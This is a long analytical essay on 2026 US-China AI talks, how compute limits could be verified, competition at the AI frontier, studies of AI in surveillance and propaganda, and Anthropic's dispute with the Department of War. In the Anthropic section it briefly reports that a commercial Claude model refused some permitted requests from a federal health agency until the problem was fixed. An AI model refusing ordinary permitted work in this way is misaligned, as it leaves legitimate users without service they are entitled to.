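Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that military uses of AI should involve humans. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his remarks, which contain two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general who approved an operation and then let AI choose every target would break the first rule but not the second.

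VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless armies define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

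It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The two sides had confirmed it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still expected it that month. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), he proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result. The talks have not necessarily failed, since the officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting, but there is no public result to count as a success.

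More is publicly known about military contacts. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint statement that covered nuclear risk reduction. The Bulletin's board had asked for talks among these three countries, but wanted them to cover military AI as well.

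### How states could verify an AI agreement

The checks might be missing because the two governments lack the will or the tools to carry them out. Suppose two countries agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold above which an executive order by President Biden required American companies to report training runs. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and what they had been used for.

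Counting chips gives an upper limit on what a country could have done:

Operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds

A leading chip of the early 2020s could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. On these assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 29 days, and 10,000 chips would need about 290 days. The number of chips a country has therefore doesn't show whether it has broken the rule, because fewer chips can still reach the limit by running for longer.

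Sales records, export licences and customs checks already provide rough counts of chips, but they miss smuggled ones. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told a congressional hearing in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). A reliable count would probably need a register that tracked each chip from the factory, and no international body keeps one.

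Large data centres are harder to hide than chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power equipment this requires. A site with 10,000 chips would draw only about 14 megawatts, similar to an ordinary data centre. Even when outsiders find a site, they can learn little from the air about what it is used for, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. No treaty gives one country's inspectors the right to enter another's AI data centres.

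Inspectors who did get in would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used a share f of the declared chips and left a trace on each of them, the chance that a random sample of n chips would include at least one is approximately:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a run used 1% of a country's declared chips, inspecting a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detecting it, whether the country declared a hundred thousand chips or several million. But if the run used only undeclared chips, even inspecting every declared chip would not detect it.

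The trace is the least developed part. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep a record of the data and settings it used. Inspectors could repeat a short stretch of the training from a snapshot, rather than the whole run, on a computer they trusted and check whether the result matched the record.

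Engineers would have to solve several problems first. Repeating a large training run does not produce exactly the same result, because small differences in the order of calculations change it, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match must be. A state that owns the chips can also open and tamper with them. The training record would contain valuable secrets, so the trade-off between transparency and security applies here too. Governments may also distrust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that they existed, but an agreement might require features of this kind.

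| Task | Available now | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Sales records, export licences, customs checks | An international register of chips |
| Find and inspect data centres | Satellite images, electricity data, spying | A right of entry for foreign inspectors |
| Check what chips were doing | Companies' own logs, and signed reports from some chips on the software they run | Tamper-resistant snapshots, repeated training, sensors on cables |
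| Test finished models | Tests of models that developers publish or share voluntarily | Joint tests of secret models |

The United States and China can each test the other's open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. In 2025 the American government published its own tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Chinese researchers can likewise test American open-weight models. This does not work for models that a company keeps to itself, and an agreement on loss of control would mostly concern those.

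Nobody could sign a full verification agreement now, because the tools for it are missing. The two governments could take smaller steps without those tools, but they have not published a definition of a serious incident, named the officials who would answer an alert, or written down what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen.

### Whether the talks refute the pessimists

An optimist can point out that Trump and Xi are the kind of leaders the pessimists have in mind. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and China is a closed autocracy. They still agreed to a dialogue, and it did not collapse when the United States tightened its export controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. Talks also did not stop as American democracy weakened. Biden's government held one round of AI talks with China, while Trump's held a first round and scheduled another within about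 a year of the steepest fall in the US V-Dem score.

This shows that such leaders will talk, but few pessimists deny that, and the Bulletin's board itself called for talks. Diplomacy may also have increased because AI systems became much more capable between 2024 and 2026, which gave both governments more to fear. The talks might have gone even faster under other leaders.

Pessimists can reply that they would expect everything in the table, because governments that do not want outsiders to look inside will agree to statements, meetings and telephone lines but nothing more. The Shenzhen understanding is also an extreme case of a promise that may not outlast the leaders who made it, since it is unwritten and depends heavily on two men. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports Trump's assurance to Xi that the two countries would stay out of trouble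 while both men held power. Trump has two years left in office.

But the same table is also evidence against blaming autocratization for the lack of checks. The commitments that China and the United States made in 2023 and 2024, when V-Dem still classed the United States as a liberal democracy, were no easier to verify than those of 2026. Nearly all the countries that signed a separate leaders' declaration in Seoul in 2024 were democracies, and it did not provide for inspections either. Both democracies and autocracies have refused to sign texts. If autocratization in the United States were the main obstacle, the earlier agreements should have been noticeably stronger.

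China was an autocracy throughout, so this comparison cannot rule out Chinese secrecy as a cause. In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The member states, almost all of them democracies, have thus accepted common oversight. But they are also not military rivals, they had decades of shared institutions to build on, and the act exempts military AI. The contrast is equally consistent with autocracy preventing oversight and with rivalry preventing it.

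The optimists have shown that talks can begin under nationalist and autocratic leaders, which matters because talks usually come before anything stronger. The pessimists are right that nothing so far limits what either country can build. Neither point settles whether autocracy or rivalry is the main reason for the lack of limits.

### What would favour either reading

A written duty to report incidents would be the clearest early sign of progress. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The agreement had no inspections, but it specified what each side had to report and when. It came eight years after the two countries set up their hotline, and inspectors did not enter missile sites until 1988, so the lack of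 inspections two months after the announcement of an AI channel proves little. The Soviet Union accepted the duty despite being an autocracy, so if China and the United States never write down an equivalent for AI, autocracy alone will not explain why.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. An announcement there that "the channel is open" would add little, but a text that defined a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and named an office in each country would move the channel from the bottom of the table to near the 1971 agreement.

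Use of the channel would be better evidence than its existence. American and Chinese defence officials have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. China cancelled the maritime safety talks in 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. If either government suspended the AI dialogue over chips or Taiwan, the pessimists would have a strong case that cooperation lasts only while it is convenient. If China suspended it, as it did the maritime talks, they could reasonably connect this to a political system in which no legislature or newspaper can ask the leader to explain the decision.

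An absence of alerts would prove little, so a fairer test would compare the alerts with incidents that victims, journalists or security companies made public. Suppose that ten serious incidents involving Chinese or American models came to light over two years. The optimists would have good evidence that the channel worked if the responsible government had reported eight of them before the other side found out, but if it had reported only one, the channel would be mostly symbolic.

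Knowing what each government had reported would also help separate the effects of autocracy from those of rivalry. A pattern of Washington reporting its incidents and Beijing concealing comparable ones would support the Bulletin's argument. If both concealed them, rivalry would be the better explanation, and a more democratic China would not by itself solve the problem.

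## Whether AI already concentrates power and strengthens autocrats

Much of the argument about AI and power concerns systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already check whether control of the most capable AI is passing to fewer organisations and whether AI helps autocrats stay in power. These claims need separate evidence, because either could be true without the other.

### How many developers are at the frontier

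The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 on its release in March 2023 and led the index for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

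That count somewhat overstates the competition because it includes times when a company overtook its own best model. In Epoch AI's list of record holders, OpenAI's o1 passed OpenAI's o1-mini (September 2024) in December. OpenAI had led for more than six months when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies since GPT-4, which is still one every few months.

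At least nine developers had a model within 13 points of the leader in June 2026:

| Developer | Country | Best model by June 2026 | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 |
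| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 152.7 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.4 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 149.7 | 11.6 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 |

The highest score on the index has risen since then, and the margins of error are wide. Epoch's range for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 152.5 to 163.0, includes the scores of both models ranked above it.

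Epoch's scores show no sign that control is narrowing, since as many developers were close to the leader in June 2026 as at the end of 2025. At the end of 2025, six of the nine developers were within nine points of the best model: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In June 2026 the number was again six, but Meta, Alibaba and Z.ai had replaced xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is a rough check, because six months is a short period and nine points is an arbitrary cut-off.

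Frontier AI is much more concentrated by country. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, averaging seven.

Open-weight models are closer. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed models. But the gap in months depends on the method. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. By either estimate, a capability that one company controls today will probably be available for anyone to download within a year. Open-weight models are this close largely because of Chinese companies, which made all three in the table.

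### What it costs to lead and to follow

Few organisations can afford to compete with the largest AI developers, and a university or a small country could not. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Spread evenly, those commitments come to $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue at the time. Revenue has grown quickly since, but a company that wants to compete on this scale needs investors and lenders willing to wait years for a return.

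Catching up costs far less than leading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls that figure speculative. DeepSeek probably used about 10²⁵ for V4-Pro, which was released nine months later and scores slightly higher. That is roughly a fiftieth as much computation, and less than half of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which scores 24 points lower than V4-Pro. These estimates leave out failed experiments, staff and the cost of serving customers, and a follower may save money by training on a leader's answers. But they explain how the lead can change every few weeks even though almost no one can afford to compete for it. The few companies that can afford it cannot stop one another from catching up, and a second group follows months behind on much smaller budgets.

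New companies can also become large quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from roughly $100 million at the end of 2023 to roughly $9 billion two years later. This makes a permanent monopoly by today's leaders less likely, though a newcomer starting now would need far more money than Anthropic did in 2021.

This could change suddenly. If one company automated its own research and moved far ahead, the past record of short leads would be a poor guide. The index also covers only models that Epoch could test, and a company might keep a better one for its own use. Signs that the field is narrowing would include a lead that lasted a year again, open-weight models falling further behind, or several developers dropping out because they could no longer raise money.

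### What market data cannot show about political power

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European specialists on AI policy in mid-2024. Only 22 of the 203 people invited answered that round of the survey. Of those, 55%, or about a dozen, were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies. It was the most common concern, ahead of disinformation at 46%. These answers show that some well-informed people were worried, but they are not evidence that power had become concentrated.

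Market figures are not good evidence about whether AI concentrates power, because a market can look competitive even when power is concentrated. Three American companies could take turns at the top of the index every seven weeks while a single government held leverage over all three. They could also compete hard for customers while lobbying together against a law none of them wanted.

Influence also depends on what a product does and who relies on it. A company with a tiny share of the AI market may run the only system that a police force uses to decide whom to stop. A larger company that sells writing software to millions may have no comparable power over anyone, because its customers can switch.

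China's facial recognition industry had thousands of firms in the second half of the 2010s, but many of them sold to the police of a one-party state.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best study on AI and autocracy, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined whether those sales helped the party. It tested whether unrest leads Chinese local governments to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether they help the companies that make the technology.

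They took their data on unrest from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. The data covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, each linked to a prefecture, the level of government below the province. They then matched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial recognition firms, and found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other security agencies. In one, signed in August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

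The first test compares each prefecture's purchases with its unrest in the previous quarter:

Purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between prefectures, such as a rich city buying more of everything. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country at once. The controls include local income, population and tax revenue.

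Beraja and colleagues found that about 18 more unrest events in a quarter led to about 0.7 more security contracts in the next, when the average was 1.7. That is a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases for a rise of one standard deviation in unrest, where a standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies. Purchases hardly rose before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, with a larger share of them in desk jobs.

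Something else might cause both the unrest and the purchases, such as a new local leader who angers residents and also likes technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather to predict unrest, because a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but has no obvious connection with a police budget. They used an algorithm to select the best predictors from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, taking account of whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest these conditions predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

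### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

A simple comparison of unrest in places with and without facial recognition would mislead, because the places that buy it are the ones with the most unrest. It could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how prefectures with different amounts of AI responded to weather that usually brings people out:

Unrest = a × AI stock + b × protest weather + c × (protest weather × AI stock) + prefecture and quarter effects

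Here "AI stock" is all the AI the local security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. If the technology suppresses unrest, c should be negative, meaning the same weather produces fewer events where the police have more AI.

The estimate for b was 0.92 and for c was −0.23. With an average stock of AI, a large improvement in protest weather (one standard deviation) would lead to about 17 more events. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it would lead to about 13 more, a quarter fewer. Adding cameras more than doubled AI's effect, although cameras without AI had no clear effect.

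Several checks support this reading. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not significantly weaken the link between weather and unrest, which suggests that policing matters, and not just a well-run or modern local government. Neither a prefecture's past unrest nor its leader's prospects of promotion could explain the result, which also held after adjusting for police hiring.

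The estimate is imprecise, though its direction is fairly well established. In the version with all the controls, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about −0.02 to −0.51, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 2% to more than 50%.

### Whether repression helped the industry

For the last test, Beraja and colleagues treated a security contract as politically motivated if the prefecture had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They admit this is a proxy, since motives do not appear in the contracts. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had produced about 10 more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49%. Many were for shops and other commercial customers. Likely reasons for the increase include the contract income and access to police data, which a firm can reuse to train other products.

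Firms with these contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a place with similar unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that other firms lost out.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other. Unrest leads governments to buy AI software, the purchases pay for better software, and better software makes the next purchase more useful. This goes against a long-standing view in economics that dictatorships discourage innovation because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they create. Beraja and colleagues point out that the idea also applies outside autocracies, since American military research produced the internet.

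### The limits of the Chinese evidence

Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. A government can survive a great deal of local unrest, and suppressing protests might even make it harder for central officials to learn which local officials are failing.

Unlike the weather, a prefecture's stock of AI is not close to random. A prefecture that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways, through informers or pressure on families. The researchers ruled out some of these explanations but could not measure all of them.

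News reports are an imperfect record of protest in a country with censorship. The researchers found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is less likely to explain the results. It still could if police who bought AI also became better at keeping every kind of incident out of the news.

The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments. In Xinjiang, where the state's surveillance of the Uyghurs is most intense, the provincial government signed almost 40% of the security contracts. The results therefore describe ordinary policing in the rest of China better than surveillance in Xinjiang. Unrest was also concentrated in a few prefectures. The average across prefectures was 2.4 events per quarter, but the standard deviation was 18.5, so big restive cities probably have a strong influence on the results.

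Finally, the data end in 2020 and cover one technology in one country with an unusually capable state. A poorer autocracy could buy the same cameras but lack the trained officers to act on what they show.

### Surveillance exports

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, counted 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. The economists did not find this pattern in American exports of AI or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies, so it does not simply reflect China's close trading relations with autocracies.

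Countries that bought the technology also tended to have declining institutions. This fits the fear that China is helping other countries become more autocratic, but it fits equally well with leaders buying the technology because they had already decided to tighten control. The paper has no outside source of variation, such as the weather, to separate the two explanations. A signed deal also does not prove that anyone installed the system or that it worked. There is strong evidence that autocrats want this technology, but only weak evidence that importing it keeps them in power.

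### Generative AI in censorship and propaganda

Facial recognition helps a state find people, while generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, is more useful for controlling what people read. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. This kind of censorship can be harder to notice than a blocked web page, because a person who gets a bland reply from a chatbot may not realise that anything is missing.

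Language models can also be used to censor online posts. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, apparently built so that a language model could flag sensitive posts. A language model may recognise jokes and historical allusions that a keyword filter misses. In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts, probably run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with the code and sales material for a tool to track protests in Western countries.

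Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans, published as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024). Among people who read nothing, 24% agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read real articles from foreign propaganda campaigns and 44% of those who read versions written by GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so newer models would probably do at least as well. But participants gave their opinions immediately after reading, and many might have changed their minds again within a week.

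Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found in *Generative Propaganda* (2025) that a Russian-linked website published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it began using OpenAI's models, and that readers found them as persuasive as before. Propaganda had become easier to produce, but it still needed an audience. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns and had found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the audience of any of them.

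Most of these studies concern foreign audiences. Autocrats need propaganda mostly at home, where they may already control television and the press, and where AI might add little. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of AI propaganda on a regime's survival as carefully as Beraja and colleagues studied cameras.

### Six systems in six countries

Democracies use surveillance AI too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (June 2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six systems in six countries, following each from the original idea through purchase, testing and use. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight or police use of welfare and transport records. The table gives the regime classes they used, which predate V-Dem's downgrading of the United States.

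| System | Country and regime | Use | A problem the study describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States, liberal democracy | Reads licence plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Look for suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
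| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel (used in Gaza), electoral democracy | Recommended military targets | About 10% of identifications were wrong, and analysts reportedly checked each for 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Combines police, medical, location and other data in Xinjiang | It singles out Uyghurs, and simple rules determine detentions |
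| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Takes payment by face in the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues expected the features to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. Both the American and the Israeli systems, for example, had safeguards that existed mainly on paper. Sfera began as a convenience for passengers, but police later used it to arrest former protesters ahead of public holidays, before any protest had begun. The harm also did not depend on advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform collects data with sophisticated cameras, but much of its decision-making follows fixed rules.

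The study also distinguishes centralised systems from fragmented ones. The Chinese and Russian systems are the most centralised, because the executive controls many sources of data and few people can object. Flock Safety's system is the most fragmented. Its cameras operate in over 6,000 American cities, and customers such as businesses and homeowners' associations own the data they collect. Informal sharing with the police can get around state laws on licence plate data. When someone misuses the system, the company, the police and the customer can each blame another, and no single official can switch it off. Dispersing control therefore doesn't always protect people, because it can leave nobody responsible.

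### Why six cases cannot give a rate

Sania and colleagues chose six systems that credibly used AI and counted as surveillance, predictive policing or information control. The systems also had to come from different kinds of regime and have enough public documentation in English. These criteria suit a comparison but make the six systems a poor sample. The researchers deliberately picked types of system that can support repression, and the need for documentation favours systems that journalists and human rights groups had already investigated, often because something had gone wrong.

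Even a random sample of six would be too small to show much about how common a feature is. If all six cases had some defect, the true share of such systems with it could still plausibly be as low as 61%, because at that rate the chance of finding it in all six would be about 5% (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). A comparison of rates between four democracies and two autocracies would be even weaker.

The cases refute the claim that only autocracies build AI with these features, but they do not show that the regime makes no difference. The researchers compared the presence of features, not the amount of harm, and a biased fraud check in Amsterdam does far less harm than mass detention in Xinjiang. They also left for later work the features that might prevent abuse, where one would expect a democracy to have the advantage.

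Their evidence partly supports that expectation. Amsterdam officials formally ended SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, making it the only one of the six systems to be formally ended. Lavender may also be out of use, though nobody has confirmed it. Outside evaluators examined SlimmeCheck and the British vans. Information about oversight was scarcest for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems. Democracies may be about as likely as autocracies to build a harmful system but more likely to discover the harm and stop, at least when the military is not in charge. However, the American and British systems are expanding despite the problems found in them.

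### AI in the hands of citizens

Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that two earlier technologies, mobile internet and social media, helped protest movements in a range of countries. AI can also help people monitor their governments. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie that finds and publicises suspicious expense claims by members of Congress. In 2017 the journalist Peter Aldhous trained an algorithm on the flight paths of known FBI and Homeland Security aircraft, then used it to search more flight records than most newsrooms could have checked by hand. He found surveillance planes that the American public did not know about.

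AI can also protect people who speak out. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that they could hide their own identities from the police. In Belarus in 2020, the artist Andrew Maximov showed that facial recognition software could identify riot police behind their masks, though Alexander Lukashenko remained in power.

Repression may also make a dictator's own AI worse. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that frightened people hide their opinions, so data from a repressive society contain less information about who opposes the government. A system trained on those data will miss more of its targets. Yang also finds that adding more data of the same kind helps little, while adding data from freer societies does help. If Yang is right, autocrats will have lasting trouble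 predicting dissent. The problem is smaller for facial recognition, because people can hide their opinions more easily than their faces.

These examples show what citizens can do with AI, but no one has measured how often they succeed. Most successes also depended on something besides software. Rosie can find a false expense claim, but a newspaper has to print it and a prosecutor or the voters have to act on it, whereas police who identify a protester can make the arrest themselves. Cheaper AI for everyone therefore helps citizens most where courts, elections and the press already work. The police gain most from it where these institutions are failing.

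## Who sets the limits on AI inside a state

Legislatures, courts and regulators can limit what a government does with AI, and a company that supplies the AI can try to do the same. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. The government responded by ordering federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

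To judge how firmly a limit restrains people in power, it helps to ask whom it binds, who checks compliance, who can remove it, and what the consequences of a breach are. Anthropic's limits were weak by these criteria, which makes the force of the government's reaction more surprising.

### Anthropic's contract with the Department of War

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a largely undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and allowed, for example,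 offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no practical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Only the department could check whether the limits were being followed. If an analyst had used Claude to track American protesters, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a newspaper.

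In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, politely exchanged draft wording by email.

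Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

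Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used a Truth Social post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth followed with his own post, and the department issued formal designations the next week. The table shows what each measure did and its status in late November.

| Measure | Date | What it did | Outcome |
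|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for some to phase them out | Blocked by a permanent injunction |
| Hegseth's directive | 27 February | Barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Struck down |
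| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | 3 March | Let the department exclude Anthropic from its supply chain | Upheld, with a request for rehearing pending |

### The case for the government

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders decide how the military fights, and that Anthropic wanted a veto. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche likewise wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

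The argument deserves more respect than the posts' language might suggest. Americans can vote out a president but not the head of Anthropic. If every supplier set its own conditions, the limits on soldiers might depend on whose software the army had bought that year. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object to another company's, such as a ban on using its models to investigate its own investors.

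The department also had practical worries. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government's lawyers later abandoned that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. They also cited incidents from the two sides' dealings:

- In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.
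- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a contractor. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.
- According to Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

The last of these is the most damaging to Anthropic, because a commander under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and an exception that only the company can grant does look like a veto.

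### The case for Anthropic

Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation and that military decisions belonged to the government. He objected to autonomous weapons partly because the company's own testing had convinced it that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

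He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies, for example, have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An official learns little from a list of one phone's movements, but an AI system could combine millions of such lists with other records and describe the private life of almost anyone. Much of this might count as a lawful use.

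The word "lawful" is also a weak limit on weapons. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a departmental directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department wrote the directive and can change it, so its promise to stay within the rules means less than it would if another body set them.

A statute would meet the best arguments on both sides. If Congress banned AI-assisted mass surveillance of Americans, elected representatives would have set the limit, and it would bind the department regardless of supplier. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal can delay a use of AI but rarely prevent it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater", according to an article the government submitted to the court. Researchers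 propose buying from several suppliers as one safeguard against AI-enabled coups, but this protects the public only if more than one supplier is willing to refuse.

The government was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. It has a much weaker case for ordering a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude in its payroll office. That order showed other suppliers what they might lose by refusing, but it did nothing to restore military control over military decisions. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By contrast, if the department had secretly broken the limits, it would have risked little more than a contract dispute.

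### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for the company on 27 August. The defence procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the department had skipped steps Congress required. For example, the department had to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but its records did not show which alternatives it had considered.

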